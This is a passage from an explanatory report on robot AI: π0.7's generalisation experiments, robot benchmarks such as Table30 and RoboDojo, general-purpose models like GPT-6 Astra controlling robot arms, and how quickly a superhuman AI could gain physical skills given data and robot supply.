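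(Thirty attempts can't produce a rate of 80.6%, so the true number may have been slightly different.) With about 30 attempts, the operators' success rate is accurate only to within 14 percentage points, so π0.7 could be noticeably better or worse than they were. The operators would also have improved with practice. The result is good evidence that a skill can move from one robot to another, but it doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as a practised operator.

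π0.7 did not simply repeat the movements from its folding data. On the smaller robot, operators often tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the UR5e arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits their size and position better. It may have learned how to fold from one robot and how to grip from the other, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

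Earlier models could also transfer simple tasks between similar robots. π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well at setting a table with a robot that had no recordings of that task. The table-setting data came from several other types of robot, which made transfer easier. π0.7 did clearly better than the earlier models when the robots differed more, as when a single UR5e arm had to put shirts in a bag and the only recordings of that task came from the small two-armed robot.

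### Instructions that contradict the training data

A robot policy can ignore its instructions if the scene usually reveals what to do. Ai and colleagues designed two tests that a policy would fail if it did this.

In the training data, a robot clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In the "reverse" test, it had to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub, earning one point for each item. A policy that repeated the sorting from its training data would score zero. In the second test, the robot had to take a plate out of the microwave and put it in the fridge. The training data contained recordings of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but none of the opposite task.

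π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tests. On the microwave task, however, it needed the generated pictures to succeed. The image model could draw the plate in the fridge, and π0.7 then had to make the scene match the picture. Web data probably helped the image model to do this, but its robot data may also have included plates in fridges, at the beginning of recordings of the usual task.

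The pictures also helped with indirect instructions. All three models could pick up a spoon when told to directly. π0.7 was better than the others at requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and adding pictures improved its performance further. Ai and colleagues credit the image model with some of the understanding needed for these requests.

### Talking a robot through a new task

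π0.7 could do some short new tasks from an instruction alone. It pushed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker and wiped a pair of headphones, although the team had collected no robot data for these tasks. Longer tasks were harder. When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts, but it didn't finish, as Ai and colleagues show in a video.

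The robot did much better when a person coached it with one instruction at a time, for example telling it to open the air fryer, then pick up the sweet potato, put it in and close the drawer. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly even with coaching because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough.

The team then used the coaching sessions to train the network that writes π0.7's subtasks. It learned to predict the coach's next instruction from the camera images, the overall task and the instructions so far, and its predictions replaced the coach's instructions. On five new tasks, including toasting a bagel, the robot did about as well as it had with a live coach. Nobody teleoperated the robot through these tasks, so the new data taught it which step to take next but not how to move.

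The air fryer experiment suggests that π0.7 already had most of the movements it needed but couldn't put them in order. This is somewhat surprising, because any good language model can list the steps for using an air fryer. π0.7 may have struggled to match each step to what the cameras showed and to detect when the step was complete.

Scores on such tasks can also make a robot seem more capable with a new appliance than it is. Loading the air fryer was worth four points, one each for opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the drawer. Picking up a vegetable is routine for π0.7, so it could earn a quarter of the points without touching the air fryer.

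### How new was the air fryer?

Ai and colleagues searched the training data for air fryers and found two of their own recordings in which a robot closed one, and others in DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different robot arm. They describe all of these as quite different from the sweet potato task, and think π0.7's knowledge probably came from both robot recordings and web pretraining.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes how different the task of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer was from π0.7's training data. In the DROID video, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. The training data therefore included nearly the whole task, though performed by another robot with another object.

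Lucy Shi, who worked on π0.7, says in an interview in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that it is very hard to trace the source of the model's knowledge or predict where the model will fail. The π0.7 paper acknowledges the same problem. Even if the team did not deliberately collect data for a task, related movements may appear in its data under another label or as part of another job.

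Ai and colleagues argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills, and that the practical benefit is the same either way. This is reasonable if the only goal is to complete a task such as loading an air fryer, but it is less reassuring about how the robot will handle a machine that appears nowhere in its data. If π0.7 depends on close matches like the DROID video, its success rate on truly unfamiliar tasks could be well below 60%.

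### Web knowledge or varied robot data?

The best evidence about the source of π0.7's abilities comes from an experiment that removed part of its robot data. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the 20% of data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. On some of the short new tasks, the version without the most varied data did much worse than both the other version and the full model. Since the two reduced datasets were the same size, variety must have mattered more than quantity.

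This could mean that training on many tasks gives a model a more general ability to handle new ones. But the most varied data is also the most likely to include recordings that resemble an unusual test task, so removing it may have hurt performance just because it took away the closest matches.

Ai and colleagues report no similar experiment for web knowledge, such as training π0.7 from a backbone without web pretraining. The closest substitute is to compare the robot's performance with and without pictures from the web-pretrained image model.

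| Test | Effect of adding generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Moving food from the microwave to the fridge | critical for success |
| Following indirect instructions | improvement |
| Folding laundry with the UR5e arms | large improvement |
| Kitchen tasks with coaching | improvement |
| Short new tasks | about the same |

The pictures helped most when a goal was unusual or hard to describe. They made little difference on the short new tasks, where the most varied robot data helped a lot. This fits the results for RT-2 and π0.5, where web data helped robots understand instructions but did not give them new movements.

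The comparison is only a rough guide to the value of web data, though. Some of the image model's benefit came from the robot recordings and videos of people it was also trained on, and π0.7 still has a web-pretrained backbone when it runs without the model's pictures. A fairer test would compare two image models trained on the same robot data, only one of which was first trained on web data.

Better use of robot data may also explain much of π0.7's progress over π0.6, whose architecture it extends. π0.7 trained on attempts by the π*0.6 specialists, which had practised single tasks by trial and error. It matched the specialists' success rates at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it was faster at building boxes and folding varied laundry. A version of π0.7 trained without any recordings of policies controlling robots did worse on each of these tasks.

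### Tests by other organisations

Physical Intelligence designed and ran all of these tests itself. RoboChallenge is an online service that tests policies from many developers on real robots. Its main benchmark, Table30, has 30 tabletop tasks, such as watering a plant or plugging in a network cable, spread across four types of robot.

Table30 shows how much performance drops when one policy has to do many tasks. On the specialist track, developers train a separate policy for each task, while on the generalist track, one policy has to do all the tasks for a given robot. Table30 doesn't measure performance on unseen tasks, because developers can train on demonstrations of all 30 tasks.

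| Model | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | not listed | 9.0% |
| π0.5 | 42.7% | 17.7% |
| DM0 | 62.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | not listed | 45% |

The first three rows come from *DM0* (DM0 Team, 2026) and give scores as of February 2026. *DM0* describes a model from the companies Dexmal and StepFun, and Dexmal also helped create RoboChallenge. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives the last score, from June. According to 智东西's *榜单之外* (2026), the best success rate on Table30 rose from a little over 40% to nearly 70% in the benchmark's first year, up to November 2026. These are probably specialist scores, since the starting figure matches π0.5's specialist score.

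The success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten trials per task, or 300 in total. Each overall score is then accurate to about 5 or 6 points. Qwen-RobotManip's lead over DM0 is therefore barely large enough to be convincing, but the drop from 62.0% to 37.3% is far too large to be chance.

As a generalist, DM0 still stacked coloured blocks and put a cup on a coaster every time, but its success rate fell from 80% to 20% at plugging in the network cable and from 90% to 20% at putting a pen in a pencil case. The architecture was the same and the generalist had seen demonstrations of every task, so it must have been hard for one set of weights to learn many precise movements at once.

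Part of the gap could be due to less training on each task. From the published settings, each specialist processed between 1.3 million and 4.8 million training examples. On the robots with 11 tasks, the generalist processed only about 1.2 million per task, if they all had equal shares. But one robot had just two tasks, so the generalist had about 6.4 million examples of each, more than any specialist. It still did much worse, falling from 100% to 50% at moving objects into a box and from 90% to 0% at pressing three buttons. (The button specialist had also learned to track its progress, which may account for some of that difference.)

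Success on familiar benchmark tasks may not carry over to new conditions. In November 2026, the company Robbyant held a contest in which 15 teams had 48 hours to adapt its LingBot-VLA 2.0 model to a real robot. The organisers supplied 647 demonstrations for three tasks, but none for some items in the fruit-and-vegetable task, such as star fruit and green peppers. 智东西 reports that teams had to record their own by teleoperation. One team added more than a hundred demonstrations that didn't match the test well, and never beat its first-round score.

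*RoboDojo* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark introduced in July 2026, comes closer to testing new tasks. In one part, policies must combine skills from their training data to do unfamiliar tasks, much as π0.7 had to with the air fryer.

Robots have recently improved quickly on external tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robot benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over the year to August 2026, then to 43% by late November.

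### Reliability in deployment

Even 80% success is too low for most unsupervised work. A robot that succeeds at each task 80% of the time will finish a five-task chore in only 33% of attempts (0.8⁵), assuming that failures are independent. At 99% per task, it would finish 95% of the time. Companies therefore train commercial robots for specific jobs and have people ready to step in.

In Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026), two customers describe how they use π0.6. One of them, Ultra, uses robots to pack online orders in warehouses. One robot worked a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy", but the company doesn't define the figure. If it refers to time, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it refers to items, a robot packing 150 an hour would need help with about five of them. Either rate could be commercially useful because one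 remote worker can watch over several robots, but neither would allow a robot to work alone.

The other customer, Weave, uses robots to fold laundry in homes and laundromats, and its remote specialists also step in when a robot has trouble. Weave compared two versions of π0.6, both fine-tuned for folding. The version whose pretraining also included Weave's data needed half as many interventions per load and had 42% fewer runs of repeated missed grasps. Data from the job thus improved reliability even in a model already trained on broad data.

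By October 2026, Physical Intelligence was letting outside companies fine-tune its newest models over the internet. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the same process for nearly every application, from cooking to manufacturing. Developers collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. One company, Almond, took only four days to get its robot to smooth the rough edges of parts for its own assembly. But most of the robots depended on a model running in the cloud, and some had network connection problems, which better training can't fix.

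## Can a general-purpose language model control a robot directly?

A general-purpose model can now control a robot arm without further training if the task is slow and mistakes are easy to correct. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41% of trials on a varied set of real tasks, twice the earlier model's rate.

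Training a VLM into a policy can erase some of its knowledge or leave it unused. A general-purpose model can instead control a robot with its weights unchanged, so its knowledge stays intact. It takes in images and outputs words, numbers or code, which other software turns into movement. However, it reacts far more slowly than a VLA.

### From choosing skills to writing code

Google's SayCan, from April 2022, used a language model to divide a request into steps. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) gives the example of cleaning up a spill, which first requires the robot to get a rag and go to the spill. The model had learned such steps from text, but separate software had to carry out each one.

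SayCan scored each of the robot's skills by multiplying the probability that a language model assigned to it as the next step by a trained network's estimate of its chance of success from the robot's current position. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "pick up the paper towel" 0.3, but the sponge is out of reach, so the estimated chances of success are 0.1 and 0.8. The products are 0.06 and 0.24, so the robot tries to pick up the paper towel.

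PaLM-E, which later became one of RT-2's backbones, also took images as input, so it could change its plan based on what had happened. It still wrote its steps in words for other policies to carry out. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (2025) has a similar role. It reasons about space and time and can write code and call tools, including a separate VLA.

In Code as Policies, a language model instead wrote short programs that called ready-made functions for finding objects and moving the arm. A program can express things that a list of skills can't, such as repeating a movement until a condition is met. But the approach relies heavily on the ready-made functions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *World Action Agent* that performance in a later benchmark of this approach fell as researchers removed the hand-designed functions.

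### Look, rehearse, move and correct

In the simplest current systems, the model receives camera images and the robot's state, then outputs a target position for the gripper. A standard calculation called inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that put the gripper there. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

World Action Agent adds a chance to try out each movement before making it:

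1. The software builds a three-dimensional model of the scene and shows the language model an overview and two close-ups of the place where the gripper will act.
2. The language model marks a target in the pictures and proposes a position and angle for the gripper.
3. A motion planner, a program that searches for a path without collisions, checks whether the arm can get there. The software draws a translucent arm in the proposed position.
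4. The language model revises the proposal if the planner rejects it or the grip looks wrong. Nothing has moved yet, so it can do this repeatedly.
5. The robot moves and the cameras take new pictures. If a bowl is slightly out of place, the model drags a point in the picture to where it should be, and the software converts this into a small movement.

The two close-ups show the scene from directions at right angles to each other. A bowl that appears to be directly above a plate in one view may be several centimetres too far forward, which is visible only in the other.

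World Action Agent averaged 75.6% success on LIBERO-PRO, the altered version of LIBERO on which VLAs often repeated familiar movements regardless of the instruction. It used a library of written skills with reference pictures, which other models had compiled from one expert recording for each task in a different set of scenes. Another agent, which writes and repairs robot programs, reached 72.0%, so the library may account for only a small part of the advantage over VLAs.

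Using such tools is a skill that models can learn. With the same tools, a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded in only 1.7% of unfamiliar tasks, but in 43.3% after Zhang and colleagues trained it on recordings of the system at work.

### What GPT-6 Astra did on real robots

In the best-known demonstration, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected GPT-6 Astra to a robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The arm cost about $150, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The first painting had crooked lines. The model reviewed the camera images after each attempt and adjusted its strokes, and by the fifth attempt the bridge was easy to recognise.

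Painting suits this kind of control because the paper stays still while the model computes its next move, the camera shows the result of every stroke, and a bad painting wastes only a sheet of paper. Other people posted videos of the model slicing cucumbers and copying a task from a recording of a person. These videos show that the model can do such tasks at least once, but they don't show how often it succeeds, since people rarely post their failures.

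The results are more mixed when trials are counted. The first two rows below come from 机器之心, and the rest come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a joint research team's study that includes eight robot set-ups.

| Task for GPT-6 Astra | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Putting a red block in a bowl | 19 of 20 |
| Fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot | 2 of 20 |
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
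| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching with a mobile robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

The model had no demonstrations of the tasks in the last four rows, but people gave it written information about each robot and sometimes advice about the task. It could probably recognise the plug and socket as easily as the block and bowl, so its failures with plugs must come mostly from difficulty with alignment and contact.

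Language models are quickly getting better at controlling robots directly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results from Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2%. With 480 trials, each success rate is accurate to within about 4 points, so the improvement is not due to chance. Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%.

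GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model in this test to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt. All 143 earlier attempts at the shirt, by various models, had failed. 量子位 gives no success rate for either task, so these could be isolated successes. Still, they make it harder to argue that this kind of control can't handle soft objects. XDOF expects models to reach the top of its scale soon.

### RoboDojo scores

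RoboDojo lets researchers compare general-purpose models with trained policies. Its main part has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, in five groups: coping with changed scenes, precision, long tasks, memory, and new tasks that combine familiar skills. A policy attempts each task 50 times and gets partial credit for completed steps. The overall score is the average of the five group scores.

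In July 2026, Chen and colleagues tested 30 trained policies, most of them VLAs. The best scored 13.07 out of 100 and succeeded in 8.80% of trials. Expert teleoperators controlling the same simulated robot scored 80.42 and succeeded in 76.03% of trials, so the tasks are feasible for that robot. On the new tasks, no policy succeeded in more than 1.67% of trials.

GPT-6 Astra then briefly led the ranking, according to Williams. On November 25, SenseTime released SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B, a robot-control model that can call a VLA or write code to move the arm, then change its approach after seeing the result. DoNews' *商汤发布机器人视觉语言模型SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B正式版* (2026) gives its average score as 34.7, which is higher than GPT-6 Astra's and about three and a half times its preview version's.

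That is well over twice the best score from July, but less than half the experts' score. Because the score includes partial credit, the model's success rate is probably lower than 34.7%. Trained policies have also improved since July. Nvidia's GR00T 2 ranked among the top three trained policies on RoboDojo in November, according to Docca. Other AI agents can call it as a tool.

### What demonstrations and extra time add

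GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo ranges from 6% to 82%, depending on how it controls the robot and how much help it gets. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compares several setups, some of which include a version of π0.5 trained on RoboDojo's demonstrations.

| Arrangement | Success | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% | 0.4 |
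| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra with notes from demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra with notes, reviewing π0.5's movements | 54.2% | 19.3 |

GPT-6 Astra made the notes before the test by studying the benchmark's demonstrations. They contained instructions, pictures, example movements and small programs, which the model could consult during each trial. A trained policy learns from the same demonstrations, so the comparison is reasonable, but GPT-6 Astra is no longer relying only on what it learned before seeing them.

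With the notes and up to ten times the standard number of steps, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 81.9% of trials. The experts succeeded in 76%, but they had only the standard number of steps. The simulation also paused whenever the model was computing. The standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, which took the model an average of 55 minutes to compute. With the longer limit, trials took over three hours on average.

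机器之心's *具身RSI的真假之争* (2026) asks whether some agents succeed in simulation because they can practise and reset a task without limit. This objection applies less to the RoboDojo result, since the model could not reset a trial or carry information from one trial to the next. But the notes were most useful when the demonstrations closely matched the test. GPT-6 Astra did worst on the group of new tasks, for which it had only notes from the other groups.

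### Supervising a trained policy

A trained policy can supply quick, practised movements while a general-purpose model checks for mistakes. In the RoboDojo results, the general-purpose model helped the trained policy π0.5 when it checked and changed the policy's movements, but not when it set subgoals.

A language model that supervises a VLA can also make it perform worse. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested several language models on simulated kitchen tasks from LIBERO. The models succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of trials when they controlled the arm themselves. They did much better when they could accept, change or replace movements proposed by a VLA called MolmoAct, but all of them did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models, failed some trials because it overruled correct proposals from MolmoAct.

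On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed, however, some of the models succeeded. Supervision may likewise have helped on RoboDojo because π0.5 rarely succeeded there by itself, which left more room for improvement than a policy that already works.

*Spotter* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy control the robot until something goes wrong. The researchers first tested whether policies could recover by themselves. They stopped π0.5 and another policy after failed grasps and gave them three more attempts, but the policies corrected fewer than one failure in ten. Telling the policies in words what had gone wrong hardly helped.

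In Spotter, a small VLM checks each action chunk while the robot keeps moving. If two checks in a row find something suspicious, or the gripper seems empty, a larger model examines the history of the attempt. It can then take over, for example by moving the arm back and to the right, before returning control to the policy. On a real robot, this raised π0.5's success rate from 53% to 83%. In simulation the gains were smaller, such as from 47.2% to 57.0% on a set of two-armed tasks.

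The history seems essential. Given only images from just after a failed grasp, GPT-6 Astra ranked a successful new attempt above an unsuccessful one 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### Robots that drive or walk

General-purpose models have also steered mobile robots, whose own software handles the wheels or legs. In Andon Labs' Butter-Bench, from October 2025, models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner in tasks related to delivering butter. The best model averaged 40%, compared with 95% for people. Anthropic's Project Fetch, from November 2025, instead tested how much Claude helped people without robotics experience program a four-legged robot. The team with Claude took about half as long as the team without it on the tasks that both finished.

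Berman and colleagues later had models steer the same type of robot directly. In simulation, the best model scored 54 out of 100 on 11 navigation tasks. On the real robot, no model completed a loop of the office corridors. Some missed a turn or treated it as already taken. One headed for a glass door because its target was reflected in it.

Simple information about direction helped more than most extra pictures. A compass reading improved navigation for every model. For the robot arm, a cursor that reported the distance to a chosen point raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The models may therefore fail at some physical tasks because they can't judge positions accurately, even when they know what to do.

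Controlling the legs directly is much harder. Balancing in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models Berman and colleagues tested could issue fewer than one. 机器之心 reports that when someone let GPT-6 Astra control a four-legged robot's movements 50 times a second, it lasted only five seconds.

### Which tasks suit a slow controller?

A slow model can still be reliable if it can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability r of ruining the task, for example by knocking the object off the table. If the model can try as often as it likes, its overall chance of success S satisfies

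S = p + (1 − p)(1 − r)S, so S = p / (p + r − pr)

If each attempt has a 25% chance of success (p = 25%) and no failure ruins the task (r = 0), the model always succeeds eventually. Its chance of success falls to 77% if one failure in ten ruins the task, and to 40% if half of them do. The formula assumes that the model notices its failures and that its attempts don't improve, but it shows why extra time helps a lot when the robot can try again, as with blocks, and little when a failure can't be undone, as with spilled water.

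Hardware faults and overheating also limit the number of attempts possible on a real robot. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, joint faults ended two of three plug-insertion trials on one arm, and a robotic hand reached 62 °C after repeated grasps. On another robot, overheating ended both attempts to collect flowers.

Some events leave no time for even one correction. A glass that slips from a gripper 20 cm above a table lands in about 0.2 seconds, while GPT-6.2 Astra takes an average of 10.1 seconds to choose its next movement. Tasks that look slow can also have such moments. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but it took another 90 seconds to do so, and the egg burned.

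Speed may not be the main difficulty with soft objects, because a shirt on a table usually stays where it is while the model computes its next action. The model has to work out from pictures where the corners are and how the cloth will move when the gripper pulls it. Better vision and reasoning could help, which may be why GPT-6.2 Astra managed to spread out a shirt without any sense of touch. They may help less with plugs and puzzle pieces, because a camera can't easily show where two parts are jammed together.

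Success also depends on what the cameras can see. GPT-6 Astra failed to put a flower in a vase with one arm because the gripper's camera couldn't see the opening. With two arms, it moved the free one until that arm's camera had a clear view, and then succeeded. Teleoperators seldom do this because they can look at the scene themselves, so policies trained on their demonstrations have few examples of it to learn from.

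General-purpose language models are still too slow and expensive to control robots in most paid work. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra took four hours and $55 to put pens in a holder. Each decision took the model 18.56 seconds, so it could make only about two in the 37 seconds a BMW production line allows for loading each part.

### How much of the work does other software do?

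"Direct" control usually means that the model chooses where the gripper should go, while other software moves the joints. GPT-6 Astra's success on RoboDojo fell from 15.6% to 9.7% when it had to specify joint angles itself. The amount of outside help varies between systems:

| System | What the general-purpose model does | What other parts do |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | ranks the next steps | trained skills carry them out |
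| GPT-6 Astra alone | chooses gripper positions | inverse kinematics finds joint angles |
| World Action Agent | proposes and corrects movements | a planner finds safe paths |
| Spotter | detects and repairs mistakes | a VLA makes most movements |
| HomeBody | chooses skills and remembers places | a skill library moves a humanoid robot |

In HomeBody, a system from Caltech and Stanford, GPT-6 Astra directed a humanoid robot that fetched medicine from a drawer and threw away a drinks carton. The developers say the system needs no training for a particular home. But 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) describes a separately developed library of skills, so the demonstration is evidence more about planning and memory than about learning to move.

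Inverse kinematics and motion planning are geometry more than physical skill. They can work out how a robot should reach a point, but not where to hold a cup or how to use tongs. When GPT-6 Astra succeeds with only this kind of help, the model is choosing the movements. It may have learned some of this skill from text, pictures and 3D modelling, but the tests can't rule out that OpenAI also trained it on robot recordings.

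People sometimes supply skills that a model lacks. GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts to grasp objects with a pair of many-jointed robotic hands. After someone wrote instructions for how the fingers should close, it succeeded all three times.

Researchers disagree about whether trained policies will remain necessary. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could eventually both reason and produce good movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would still need a smaller local model in case the internet connection failed.

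## Would an AI with superhuman reasoning also be physically capable?

An AI with superhuman reasoning would probably develop physical skills much faster than robotics companies do today, but it wouldn't have them automatically. It would need robots and time to practise with them, and building millions of robots would probably take years. Until then, it could get a lot of physical work done by instructing people.

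Fixing a leaking pipe under a sink has four requirements:

- Knowing what to do, such as closing the valve and replacing the worn seal.
- Having the motor skill to tighten a wet nut without stripping its thread.
- Having a suitable body, with an arm that fits into the cupboard. Fixing many pipes at once takes many bodies.
- Having time to practise, on real pipes or simulated ones.

Language models already meet the first requirement for many jobs. People disagree about how quickly much better reasoning would supply the other three.

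### Is operating a robot just another remote job?

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also run robots. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, and he thinks these skills are enough to operate machinery. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and they also build underwater structures and perform surgery remotely. Binder concludes that the machines have long been good enough and lack only a cheap, competent operator.

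In a more recent example from the newsletter Understanding AI, Tesla's Optimus robots had the hardware to tend a bar in 2024 but not the software, so Tesla apparently had people control them remotely.

Binder's argument is partly true by definition. Teleoperating a robot is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can do that one too. But an AI could be superhuman at reasoning without being able to do every remote job. AI systems now prove long-standing conjectures in mathematics, yet GPT-6 Astra fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 trials. These results show that an AI can be far better at reasoning than at handling objects, but they don't refute Binder, because he doesn't consider current systems close to general intelligence.

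The AI researcher Yann LeCun is more sceptical. MIT Technology Review quoted him in an October 2026 report on humanoid robots, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. He said in January that no company building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful, and he argues that methods that worked for language don't work for robotics. If he is right, better language models may not lead to capable robots. But he also seems to think that intelligence is the main thing humanoids lack, which an AI with the right kind of intelligence would supply. His claim about methods looks weaker than it did in January, because GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41% of trials on a varied set of real tasks in November.

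### From reasoning to motor skill

A superhuman AI could try to learn more from existing data. People can learn to use an unfamiliar tool in minutes, which shows that much faster learning is possible in principle, though people start with years of physical experience. An AI that was very good at AI research might find a learning method that needs far fewer recordings than today's methods. But no method can recover information missing from the recordings, and ordinary video doesn't show how hard a hand is gripping.

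The AI could also practise in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can work at once and faster than real time. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence told Understanding AI that robots can do acrobatics that are very difficult for people, but that picking up a Coke can is very hard for them. Simulation is probably part of the reason, because engineers can measure a robot's weight and joints much more easily than the friction that grasping depends on.

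Better reasoning could get around some of this uncertainty. For example, if the coefficient of friction on a 200-gram apple is between 0.3 and 0.7, each finger has to press with 1.4 to 3.3 newtons, so a policy that always grips with 4 newtons will work anywhere in that range. This doesn't work for a ripe raspberry, which 4 newtons might crush, or for a plug that jams unless the angle is exactly right. In those cases the robot has to feel or see what is happening and adjust, and its designers need real measurements to simulate the contact properly.

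Writing control software may be the AI's biggest advantage. GPT-6.2 Astra takes about ten seconds to choose a movement, but a model that slow could still write a fast control program or train a small policy to run the robot. The slowness of today's largest models is therefore a weak reason to expect a superhuman AI to be clumsy. It would still have to test its programs on real objects.

In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) thinks the control problem may be as hard as building a good hand. A robot has to plan how to get a screwdriver into a piece of machinery, react instantly when floppy material shifts, and make a new plan when it finds a stuck bolt. Superhuman reasoning should help a lot with the planning but less with the reactions, which depend on fast sensors and practice.

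Finally, the AI could organise the collection of new data. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, told MIT Technology Review that it is fundamentally flawed to think more training data is the answer. Xiaomi's results seem to conflict with the strongest version of this claim, since more handheld recordings nearly tripled its policies' success rate. But Xiaomi tested the policies on familiar tasks, so Hurst could still be right about general-purpose robots.

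### How long would practice take?

Generalist's GEN-1 learned from a little over 500,000 hours of physical work. If 1,000 machines each recorded 20 hours a day, collecting that much would take

500,000 / (1,000 × 20) = 25 days.

With 1,000 people recording 8 hours a day, it would take 62.5 days. Both figures hold only if the machines or people are available and this kind of data is enough.

Finding 1,000 machines would be easy. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, or over 1,600 a day, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Keeping all 1,000 running 20 hours a day would be harder. If each machine ran for 500 hours between faults, the fleet would need 40 repairs a day, and at first people would have to do them.

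The estimate for people is probably too optimistic. Another company would reportedly need about 1,000 people for most of a year to match Generalist's earlier collection of 270,000 hours. That is about an hour of recordings per person per working day. At that rate, 1,000 people would take about a year and a half to record 500,000 hours. An AI with enough money could hire 10,000 people and finish in about two months.

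It is much less certain that 500,000 hours is enough. GEN-1 also needed about an hour of robot data for each new task, and its published tests don't include anything like plumbing. If general physical skill took Goldberg's 100,000 years of data (about 876 million hours), 1,000 machines would need 120 years to collect it, and a million would need 44 days.

Adding more robots can't speed up everything. A thousand robots can try a thousand grips at once, but finding out whether a repaired pipe leaks after a month still takes a month. Rounds of trial-and-error learning also have to run in sequence, because each starts from the policy the last one produced. If each round of collecting data, retraining and checking the result took a day, 100 rounds would take 100 days with any number of robots. An AI with better reasoning could choose more informative trials and so need fewer rounds.

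### How many robots are there?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each kind were made worldwide in 2025 and how quickly production was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
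| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which couldn't fix a pipe however good their software was. Industrial arms are more useful, and about 5 million are in operation, according to IFR, but factories usually bolt them down and fit them with tools for one job.

Humanoid production has grown quickly in 2026. Factories shipped over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint Research figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counts for the first half of the year differ. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 and the market researcher IDC nearly 25,000, as Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese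 industry body that counted more than 40,000 from China alone. Using the lower figures, the world has made about 54,000 humanoids since the start of 2025, roughly one for every 90 industrial arms.

Few of these humanoids do productive work. According to Counterpoint Research, manufacturing accounted for 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 robots. IDC (2026) found that over 85% of deployments were for performances, education, data collection or guided tours. MIT Technology Review reports that Agility's robots do only simple jobs such as moving bins, and that the home robot 1X Neo needs a remote operator for most tasks.

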